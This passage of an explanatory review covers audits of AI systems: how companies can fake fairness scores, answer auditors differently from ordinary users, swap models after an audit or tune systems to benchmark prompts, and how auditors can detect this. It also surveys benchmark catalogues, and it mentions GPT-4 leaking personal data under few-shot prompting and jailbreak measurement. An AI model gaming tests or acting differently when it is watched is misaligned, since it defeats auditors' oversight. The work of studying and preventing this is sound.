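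answers to change ≥ (true gap − tolerated gap) × size of the smaller group

With 200 people in each group, a company that exceeds the limit by 0.01 can meet it by changing only two of the 400 answers. The auditor needs another source of information to notice the change.

An auditor can compare the audited model's answers with those they would expect from a competent model. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proves that this check fails if the company knows what the auditor expects. The theorem assumes that at least one set of answers is both fair and consistent with those expectations, so the company can find such a set and submit it.

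The auditor therefore needs private labelled data. Let *τ* be the largest disagreement with the labels that the auditor accepts, and *δ* the smallest disagreement possible for a perfectly fair set of answers. If *δ* is zero, the auditor never detects the manipulation, because the labels are already perfectly fair. If *δ* equals *τ*, detection is certain. For values in between, a formula gives the probability of detection. It assumes that every honest model is within *τ* of the labels, that all models within *τ* are equally likely, and that the company changes its answers as little as possible to reach perfect fairness. An auditor can't easily check the second assumption, so the probability is only a rough guide.

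In experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities, companies could conceal fairness gaps of 10 to 20 percentage points. Using as many as 5,000 labelled examples prevented this in one of four cases, an easy task in which models judged whether someone was smiling. On harder tasks, models make more mistakes even without manipulation, so deliberately false answers are harder to detect.

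The auditor can also compare the company's answers with decisions that ordinary users receive. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* that if the company knows the questions and the metric, an auditor with only the company's audit interface can't detect a manipulation that meets the threshold. The answers and the users' decisions don't have to match perfectly. If an auditor guesses applicants' sex from their first names and is wrong 5.8% of the time, 127 comparisons with an honest company will produce about seven mismatches. Substantially more mismatches suggest manipulation.

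In a simulation with income data, a company had to show about a third of the women it had rejected as accepted in order to pass the audit. The auditor detected this 70% of the time when it used 127 of its 750 queries for comparisons, and every time when it used about 340. More comparisons left fewer queries for measuring fairness.

The guarantee holds only if the company does not recognise the auditor among its users and the error rate of the matching comes from an independent source. If the company supplies that rate, it can exaggerate it and pass off its false answers as matching errors. The paper's formula for the smallest manipulation that lets an unfair company pass can't be right as printed, since it gives a negative number for any pass mark below 1. No single minimum can exist, because a company with a true ratio of 0.79 hardly has to lie to pass. The comparison is therefore good at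 catching large deceptions, which matter most.

Godinot and colleagues propose that the company commit to answers for a large set of records and that the auditor read a random subset of them. A cryptographic method called private information retrieval prevents the company from seeing which answers the auditor reads. It also hides the other answers from the auditor, which protects the company's model.

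Suppose the limit is 0.25, the true gap is 0.26, the groups are equal in size, and the auditor reads 400 of 2,000 answers. By the paper's formula, a company that knows which 400 will be read can pass with two false answers. If it doesn't know, 220 are enough to be 95% sure of passing. Suppose also that the auditor already knows five of the true answers and the company has an 80% chance of overlooking each one. The chance of catching the company is then 2% if it knows which 400 will be read and 37% if it doesn't.

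But the theorem gives a sufficient number of changes, and the company may need fewer. Ten false answers would bring the gap in the large set down to the limit and give the company roughly even odds of passing. Ten in 2,000 is the same share as two in 400, so the known answers would be no more likely to expose the company than if it falsified two in 400. The method is therefore a strong deterrent for a company that can't risk failing, but a weaker one for a company willing to take that risk.

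Adding more auditors doesn't by itself prevent manipulation. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), auditors pool their results, and a single dishonest auditor can make a language model look fair. Each false report resembles an honest one from an auditor who asked unusual questions. The manipulation is easier to detect across a sequence of reports, because the dishonest auditor has to keep adjusting its reports to cancel out the other auditors' results.

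### Changing the model after the audit

Even honest answers guarantee little if the company later deploys another model. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much unfairness a company could add while keeping its answers on the audited records. Their theorem assumes a fixed population and a company that can change every other decision at will. If the auditor checks *B* people, the company can always increase the gap in selection rates by at least

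(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *s* is the size of the larger group and *N* is the number of decisions whose reversal would widen the gap. If *B* exceeds *N*, the bound is zero. It is exact when the groups are equal in size.

For example, suppose a tool accepts 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The company could widen the gap by accepting the 500 rejected men and rejecting the 400 accepted women, so *N* is 900. If the auditor checks the 300 most useful people, the company can still add (900 − 300)/1,000, or 60 percentage points. A random sample of 300 would include only about 135 of the 900, so the company could add about 77 points. If the auditor checks equal numbers of men and women and keeps the sample's gap within 5 points of the true one, a further result implies that the company can add about 73 points.

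These figures are for an extreme case. When Verma and colleagues limited the company to ordinary logistic regression or a small neural network, the added gap was well below the bound. On the COMPAS data, it was very small once the auditor had checked more than about 50 people. An ordinary model can't easily reverse one person's decision without affecting similar people, although a company could add special rules for the audited records. The practical remedy is to keep checking decisions after deployment.

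### What real companies have done

All of these results come from mathematics or simulations in which researchers played the dishonest company. They show what is possible, but not how often companies manipulate audits. None of these papers documents a company falsifying a fairness score in an audit.

The nearest documented case involves scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library, a public search tool for advertisements. According to a 2025 Reuters report summarised by Godinot and colleagues, Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators searched for, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam advertisements it found. These deletions made the platform look cleaner in the regulators' searches than it was overall.

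Other cases involve discrepancies but no proof of intent to deceive. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues report in their two-source paper that researchers found differences between TikTok's official data service and its public site during the 2024 European elections. Godinot and colleagues mention that Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation, and that companies have given academics data that contained errors. Bugs and routine updates could explain such differences. Some of New York's published hiring audits used data with no visible link to real applicants, but that doesn't prove intent either.

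The small number of cases is weak evidence that companies are honest, because an auditor with only one source couldn't detect a careful manipulation. It also doesn't justify assuming that most companies cheat.

### A fixed metric or a free choice

A company can tune its system to a fixed metric or, if it may choose the metric, pick one on which the system scores well. Tuning isn't always harmful, since an employer that changes its tool so that real applicants from every group have similar selection rates has done what a selection-rate rule requires. It is a problem when the score improves only on the records or answers that the auditor sees.

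Pre-registration mainly prevents shopping for a favorable test. The company or auditor writes down the groups, metric, pass mark and method of analysis before calculating any results. Meding and Hagendorff recommend it, as do Black and colleagues. But a company usually has its data already and may have tried several metrics privately before registering one. The plan is more convincing if the auditor or regulator writes it, or if it applies to decisions the company hasn't made yet, such as the next six months of hiring. Pre-registration doesn't stop a company from tuning its system to the registered metric.

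Choosing audit tests at random from a published set makes it harder for a company to tailor its tool to them. A tool that would pass seven of ten published tests has a 70% chance of passing if one is drawn, but only a 29% chance of passing all three if three are drawn. But an honest company must be able to pass all ten. When base rates differ, no useful tool can satisfy all of demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity, so drawing among those criteria would fail honest companies by bad luck. It is fairer to fix the criterion and draw the records, months, job types or cut-offs at random.

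An auditor can also publish the fairness criterion but keep the test cases secret. Black and colleagues describe a version in which a regulator runs a lender's model on a hypothetical population the lender hasn't seen. Secrecy offers less protection if companies can keep retaking the test. A model with a 10% chance of passing by luck has an 88% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts, so the regulator has to limit attempts and replace the data regularly. The hidden population must also resemble the people the lender actually assesses, or the test won't measure how fairly the model treats them.

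## How catalogues of audit metrics are kept and revised

Auditors who keep test cases secret have to replace them periodically, and anyone who reuses a metric needs to know which version they have and what claim it supports. A metric catalogue, a maintained list of metrics and tests from which auditors choose, is meant to record this information. Existing catalogues describe their tests in some detail but give little guidance on where a score stops being valid.

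### What existing catalogues record

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for general-purpose chatbots. MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and researchers, developed it with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes version 1.0. A working group that anyone could join agreed by consensus on 12 hazards, such as violent crime, privacy and specialised advice, and wrote rules for which answers count as violations. Three suppliers then wrote the prompts.

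Under these rules, an answer to a medical, legal or financial question passes if it refuses or includes a disclaimer, and graders are instructed not to check whether the advice is accurate. A clinic's assistant could recommend a dangerous dose, add "please consult a doctor" and pass. Someone who sees only the label "specialised advice" could reuse the score without knowing that it doesn't measure accuracy.

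Eticas, an auditing company, publishes a catalogue of risks rather than test questions. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes version 3.0.0, in which each risk has a definition, a list of ways it can arise and links to 18 laws, standards and other frameworks. Eticas splits a risk in two if testing it would take two different methods, and merges risks that auditors would always test together.

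Eticas works through one risk, the leaking of personal data, using published results for an early version of GPT-4. The model never revealed an email address from earlier in the conversation when simply asked. It did so 51% of the time after seeing one example of a model revealing such data, and 84% after three. Eticas converts each rate to a severity and grades the model on the worst one, because an average would hide how easily the protection broke down.

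The thresholds depend on where the data came from. The highest severity level starts at 60% for data that a user entered and at 30% for data the model memorised in training, because nobody using the model knows that memorised data is exposed. This is a sensible way to set different thresholds for one metric. But Eticas calls the thresholds a first attempt and keeps those for other risks private, so outsiders can't check most of them.

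| | AILuminate | Eticas taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Who admits an entry | An open working group | Eticas |
| What it contains | 12 hazards, with violation rules, prompts, a scorer and grades | 70 risks, with definitions, causes and links to other frameworks |
| What stays private | The official prompts and details of the scorer | 38 risks still in development, and most test methods and thresholds |
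| What happens to old versions | Companies must label their results obsolete | Old names redirect, and each audit records the version it used |

Redirects are useful because a risk's meaning can change along with its name. The leak test used version 2.0.0, where the risk covered only personal data. Version 3.0.0 adds confidential business information, so a grade from version 2.0.0 doesn't cover everything under the new name.

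Two auditors can also use different tests for the same Eticas risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues say such audits stay comparable "at the conceptual level", which is much weaker than having comparable scores. The privacy benchmarks that Khan and Hadfield-Menell studied also shared a label but ranked models very differently.

The OECD runs a broad online catalogue of tools and metrics. Outside organisations can submit entries, so a listing is weak evidence that a metric suits a particular audit. The AI Verify Foundation offers a framework and software for running standard tests based on internationally recognised principles.

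The European standards for the AI Act could become more influential than any of these, because the Act presumes that a system complies if it meets a harmonised standard. A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing them. By October 2026 only the standard on quality management had come out, so providers apparently still had no harmonised standard for choosing accuracy or fairness metrics. Galdon Clavell and colleagues expect the standards to focus on procedures for assessing conformity.

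### Grades that move with the field

AILuminate's pass marks change over time by design. The benchmark grades a system by dividing its rate of violating answers by that of a reference system, which is the worse of the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. A system is "Very Good" if the ratio is at most 0.5, "Good" up to 1.5, "Fair" up to 3 and "Poor" from 3 upwards. Only "Excellent" has an absolute limit, of 0.1% violating answers.

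Suppose a system and the reference both give violating answers to 1% of prompts, so the system is graded Good. If better open models then bring the reference down to 0.4%, the system's rate becomes 2.5 times the reference's and its grade falls to Fair, although the system hasn't changed. A relative grade helps a buyer compare a product with current alternatives, but a clinic that can tolerate only a certain number of dangerous answers needs the underlying rate.

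Scoring mistakes also affect relative grades. AILuminate's scorer is a group of language models tuned to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. These false alarms push every ratio towards 1, although Ghosh and colleagues argue that the bias largely cancels out because the scorer grades the reference too. The table assumes that the scorer catches every violation and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers.

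| True violation rate | True ratio and grade | Measured rate | Measured ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2, Very Good | 1.2% | 0.6, Good |
| 1% (the reference) | 1.0, Good | 2.0% | 1.0, Good |
| 4% | 4.0, Poor | 5.0% | 2.5, Fair |

The systems stay in the same order, but the best one drops one grade and the worst one rises one grade. People could recheck a sample of the flagged answers to estimate the false alarm rate and correct for it.

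The grades for single hazards are less certain than the overall grade because the official test has 12,000 prompts but only 1,000 for each hazard. By the rule of three, even a perfect result on 1,000 independent prompts shows only that the failure rate is likely below 0.3%, so it can't confirm the 0.1% needed for Excellent.

MLCommons requires companies to state the version number and to say that results from retired versions are "obsolete and should not be used for safety assessment or decision-making". Companies can't advertise a score for a system whose prompts, weights or safety filters differ from those tested, and MLCommons can ban a system if the company breaks the rules. An appendix lists known weaknesses and the remedies that MLCommons had not adopted, such as comparing its prompts with those from a system in real use.

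### Public rules and private questions

Those who maintain a catalogue also have to decide how much of each test to publish. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) recommends keeping a benchmark's content private, such as its questions, answers and scoring rules, while publishing its design, which covers the construct it measures and the evidence for its validity.

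Models can memorise public test questions, which is a reason to keep them private. In one informal test, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming problems and none of ten recent ones. Publishing a test's design, however, helps outsiders judge whether it measures what its maker claims. Secrecy can also hide conflicts of interest. Scale AI, for instance, runs private leaderboards and supplies training data to model developers.

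Truong and colleagues review several economic models of this trade-off but don't add a new one. In one, by Ederer, Holden and Meyer, an evaluator announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results. For example, a developer might have ten weeks to spend on reducing bias or preventing dangerous answers. If only dangerous answers count, it will spend all ten weeks on preventing them. If a coin toss will decide which of the two counts, spending five weeks on each guarantees some reward, while working on only one does not. A developer who dislikes risk will therefore split the time.

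Random weighting can beat the best fully public scheme in that model, but only if the developer is risk-averse and knows its own strengths better than the evaluator does. In other models, secrecy has drawbacks. Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding a classifier's rules can make it less accurate, particularly when its designer doesn't know what people think the rules are. Bechavod and colleagues found that some groups can learn more than others about a hidden rule by sharing information. Developers who pool their results could learn more about a hidden benchmark than a newcomer can.

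The SAT, the US college admission test, shows that keeping questions secret can work alongside publishing other information about a test. The College Board keeps current questions secret but publishes the test specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. AI tests are harder to protect, because testing a model through a company's own servers sends the company every question, whereas a student remembers only a few. NIST, the US standards agency, protects its face recognition tests better by having vendors submit their algorithms and testing them on images it keeps private.

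Truong and colleagues also propose hiding the scoring rules and thresholds. This seems a mistake for an audit with legal consequences, because a company should be able to find out what standard it has to meet. The judge model that does the scoring can also affect a safety score about as much as the prompts do, so someone other than the catalogue's maintainers should be able to examine it. A regulator could publish the scoring rules and thresholds, keep the questions secret and let an independent auditor inspect the judge model.

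Comparing a system's results on AILuminate's practice and official prompts can reveal overfitting. MLCommons drew 12,000 of each at random from the same pool, so a system that hasn't been tuned to the practice prompts should do about equally well on both. If its violation rate is 2%, chance will rarely produce a gap of more than 0.4 percentage points, though the true margin is somewhat wider because some prompts are variants of each other. A system whose violation rate is lower on the practice prompts by much more than that has probably been tuned to them.

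This comparison fails if the official prompts leak as well. MLCommons therefore keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set. If a system does worse on these than on the old prompts, it may have seen the old ones. MLCommons' *continuous prompt stewardship* (2026) describes a new process for refreshing the prompts. It calls for measuring each new prompt's quality and the whole set's coverage and diversity, drawing on a broader range of contributors, and keeping records that others can audit.

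The MLCommons benchmark needs this upkeep in every language it covers. It offers results in English and French, and Hindi is still in development. A draft version measures how much a system's safety declines under jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training.

### Recording the context of an evaluation

These catalogues contain little information about the deployments in which a test has worked or failed. Three recent proposals would have evaluators record more of this context.

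The first is the audit card, from *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It covers who the auditors are, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. The field most relevant to reuse is the obsolescence criteria, which lists changes after which readers should stop relying on the result, such as substantial retraining, a new system component or a new deployment context.

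*EVALUATION CARDS* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) focuses on individual scores. It presents software that collects public results and traces each one to a benchmark, a subset of that benchmark and a scoring rule. The software flags results that lack the settings needed to repeat them, are thinly documented, come only from the model's developer or conflict with other results. Among about 50,000 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases.

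The software also has a field for whether a benchmark is still maintained or has been replaced, but it was blank for all 635 benchmarks, so a reader usually can't tell from the card whether a test is out of date. The blanks aren't surprising, because the field is new and voluntary. Some of the other gaps could come from the databases the software reads rather than from the original reports.

Context specification starts before anyone has chosen a metric. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes interviewing the people who will use, manage or be affected by a system, then turning their concerns into constructs and possible indicators. The results go into a "Context Brief".

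Their example is a railway company that wants software to rank job applicants. Managers ask whether the tool saves time or creates extra work, a question that becomes the construct "productivity". Others ask who benefits and who takes on new risks, and these questions become "fairness and equity". The brief also records how the tool could influence decisions. For example, a recruiter under time pressure may read only the first few applications, so the order of the list can matter even if the software rejects nobody. An impact ratio based on scores above the median would miss that effect.

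There is little evidence so far that any of these proposals changes practice. The railway example is only an illustration. People interviewed about evaluation cards liked them, and one called the time saved "huge", but Ghosh and colleagues have not measured whether the cards help readers make better decisions or lead developers to report more.

Staufer and colleagues provide a baseline for such a test. They scored 20 reports on frontier AI systems from 2023 to 2025, giving each field 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for full information. The average score was 0.86. Scores were highest for stating the report's limitations, at 1.30, and lowest for explaining how the evaluators had been chosen and paid, at 0.15. Someone could apply the same scale to later reports and compare organisations that adopted the cards with ones that didn't.

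Most of New York's hiring audits lacked a date that the law requires, so a template may not be enough. A catalogue's maintainers could list a result only once the essential fields are complete, which would give companies a stronger reason to fill them in.

### Validating a test without a benchmark

Sometimes a catalogue has no suitable entry. For example, a Norwegian public agency might want to compare language models for answering citizens' questions, but no established safety benchmark for this exists in Norwegian. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) proposes three checks that an agency can make without a set of correct answers.

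The SimpleAudit software uses one language model to play the user and another to judge the conversation. The judge rates each scenario from 0 (a critical failure) to 4, and the software converts the average to a score out of 100. Its developers tested it on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law.

The first check is whether the score reflects a known difference in safety. Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with versions whose tendency to refuse had been removed. With reasonably capable judges and simulated users, a random run of the ordinary model scored higher than a random run of the modified one at least 89% of the time. This is a low bar, and passing it doesn't show that the test can tell two ordinary models apart.

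The second check is whether the scores depend mainly on the model under test. The researchers varied that model, the simulated user and the judge, and calculated partial η² for each. This is the variation due to a factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained variation, so the values needn't add up to 1. The tested model had the largest effect (0.52), but the simulated user (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also had sizeable effects.

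The third check is whether repeated runs agree. For the ordinary models, a single run typically differed from the ten-run average by 8.3 points, and the average of nine runs differed from it by 0.9 points. Gautam and colleagues conclude that scores stabilise to within about one point after ten runs.

That conclusion is too optimistic, because the nine runs are part of the ten. Leaving out one run of ten moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, so a run 8.3 points away moves it by 0.9. If the runs are independent, a ten-run average typically differs from its long-run value by about 3 points, and the measured difference between two such models is typically off by about 4. Ten runs are enough to detect a difference of 20 points, but a difference of 5 could easily be chance.

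The choice of judge model should be checked separately. The smallest judge rated as minor or acceptable 44% of the failures that a much stronger model rated severe. The two largest local judges did so for about 10%. An agency that can't send citizens' data to an outside company could use one of those two, but should have people read a sample of the conversations.

Gautam and colleagues attach a "claim contract" to their results, under which the scores can be used to compare models only when the scenarios, rubric, judge, simulated user and settings are all held fixed. Changing any of these creates a new instrument. The scores can't be used to certify that a model is safe to deploy. When the researchers compared two models for public-sector use, Borealis and Gemma 3, which was safer depended on the type of scenario and on whether they looked at average scores or critical failures. An agency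 would therefore have to decide which failures matter most before using the comparison.

### Faults in the audit software

A well-chosen metric can still give a wrong result if the software behind it has a fault. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) found several such faults in their own work, which checked safety benchmarks by editing the questions. Changing a question's format shouldn't affect a model's score much, but changing the property under test often should.

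| Type of fault | What went wrong | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| An edit that does nothing | The scorer never received one type of formatting change for TruthfulQA or BBQ | The score looks perfectly stable |
| Unreadable answers | The program could read only 44% of one model's TruthfulQA answers and counted the rest as wrong | The score partly measures the program's reading ability |
| A scorer that departs from the benchmark's method | It checked only the most probable next words, so it ignored some valid answers | Real changes disappear |
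| Lost pairing | The analysis treated each question and its edited version as unrelated | The uncertainty looks larger than it is |
| A metric that doesn't suit the test | It rewarded changes in the answer, but a fair model shouldn't change its answers on BBQ | Fair behaviour looks like a fault |

The researchers introduced the third fault while fixing the first. They noticed it only because they read the probabilities behind the scores, so a correction to an audit program needs its own test.

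Li and colleagues propose six checks before anyone treats such an audit as confirmed. None of their ten combinations of model and benchmark passed all six, but this doesn't count against the benchmarks, because two of the checks were still only proposals, which made passing all six impossible. The study covers two small models and one team's software, so it shows that these faults happen but not how common they are.

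A catalogue could reduce the risk of measurement errors by supplying a few artificial systems with known results. For a refusal test, one system could refuse every request and another could comply with every request. If an auditor's software gave either system an ordinary score, the auditor would know that something was wrong before testing a real product.

### A full entry for the impact ratio

The Eticas entry on disparate impact defines the harm and lists four ways it can arise, including worse service for some groups and barriers for people with disabilities. It doesn't include guidance on when an impact ratio is a suitable measure, but a more complete entry could.

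| Field | Entry for the impact ratio |
|---|---|
| Construct | Difference between groups in how often they receive a favourable decision |
| Permitted claim | "At this employer, for this job and period, women's selection rate was 0.85 times that of the most selected group." It doesn't support "fair", "unbiased" or "lawful". |
| Conditions of use | A real yes-or-no decision at the operator's own cut-off, with a moderate share of people selected and groups defined in advance |
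| Minimum data | Applicants and selections for every original group, the number of people with no recorded group and how many of them the tool selected, the dates, and a confidence interval |
| Known ways of gaming | Merging groups, changing the comparison group, pooling employers, selecting favourable records, trying many models, giving the auditor different answers |
| Evidence by context | Hiring: useful for screening, but says nothing about who was suited. Mortgages: a reasonable first check. Rare fraud flags: misleading without the rates themselves. Written summaries of candidates: not suitable. |
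| Events that trigger review | A new employer, job, cut-off or model version, a marked change in who applies, or a change in the law |
| Retirement rule | Retire a pass mark when its legal or empirical basis ends. Retire the metric for a use that no longer has a countable decision. Keep old versions readable and label them obsolete. |

The entry should also give the sample size an auditor needs. Suppose two equally large groups have the same observed selection rate, so the ratio is 1. To rule out a true ratio below 0.8 with 95% confidence, the auditor needs about 250 people in each group if the tool selects 30% of them, and about 2,100 if it selects 5%. If the observed rates are 30% and 27%, a ratio of 0.9, the auditor needs about 980 people in each group. An employer with 60 applicants can report the counts but can infer little from the ratio about how the tool treats people in general.

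Missing data also needs a rule. If applicants with no recorded group could change whether the ratio meets the pass mark, the auditor should report the range of possible ratios and give no verdict.

The metric and the pass mark have separate retirement rules because they can fail at different times. If the EEOC withdraws its interpretive rules in January 2027 as projected, the catalogue's maintainers would have to review the 0.8 threshold for US employers. The ratio itself would be as informative as before, and an auditor in another country could keep using it with a different threshold or none.

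Somebody has to fund this upkeep, and the "evidence by context" field would take the most work. It could start almost empty, and each auditor who used the ratio in a new context could add the result and anything they later learned about who was actually suited. Failed uses should also be recorded, because a record of only successes would make the metric seem valid in more contexts than it is.

### A common core with local tests

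Auditors could design new metrics for each deployment instead of rechecking shared ones in every new context. Local metrics can cover the right harms and use the right cut-offs. But each new metric needs its own validation, which a small organisation may not be able to afford, and auditors could no longer compare results across deployments. A company that helps design its own test also has more room to choose one that makes its system look good.

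The alternative is to require a small common core of metrics everywhere and add local tests. Eticas organises its audits similarly, with shared definitions and thresholds for each class of system, adjustments for some sectors, and a plan for each product. The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model likewise used one definition of sepsis and one method of analysis, but a different alert threshold at each site.

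Core and local results should have to pass separately, because averaging them can hide a local failure. A medical assistant that scores 95 on general refusals and 60 on recognising emergencies averages 77.5, which would clear a pass mark of 75. The core set can be small, since it is mainly used to compare products and to detect when an update changes one.

Even a stable core of metrics needs new questions as old ones leak, and scores from the old and new versions have to stay comparable. School exams have the same problem, and one solution is to repeat some questions, called anchors, in both versions. Suppose last year's pupils averaged 80% on both the anchors and the other questions. This year's pupils average 80% on the anchors but only 74% on the new questions. The new questions are probably about 6 points harder than the ones they replaced, and the examiners can adjust the scores to account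 for this.

This works only if both versions measure the same construct, the scoring stays the same and the anchors are as difficult as before. The last condition fails if the anchors leak. If this year's AI models have seen them, the models might score 90% on the anchors and 80% on new questions that are no harder than the old ones. The tester would wrongly conclude that the new questions are 10 points harder, and would raise every model's score to compensate.

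AI testers have another option, because taking one test doesn't affect how a stored model does on the next. They can run the same frozen models on both versions of a test and use the difference in scores as the correction. The frozen models must not have trained on either version, and they must resemble the models that will be graded later. AILuminate already does part of this by comparing systems with a reference system. If new prompts double every system's violation rate, each system's ratio to the reference stays the same, but the fixed limit for Excellent becomes harder to meet.

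Linking can't convert a score from one deployment into a score for another when the change in deployment affects models differently. In Choi and Kwon's experiment, some models lost far more accuracy than others, so no single correction would fit them all. For the same reason, a clinic can't convert a shop's test result, so it has to test the model on medical cases.
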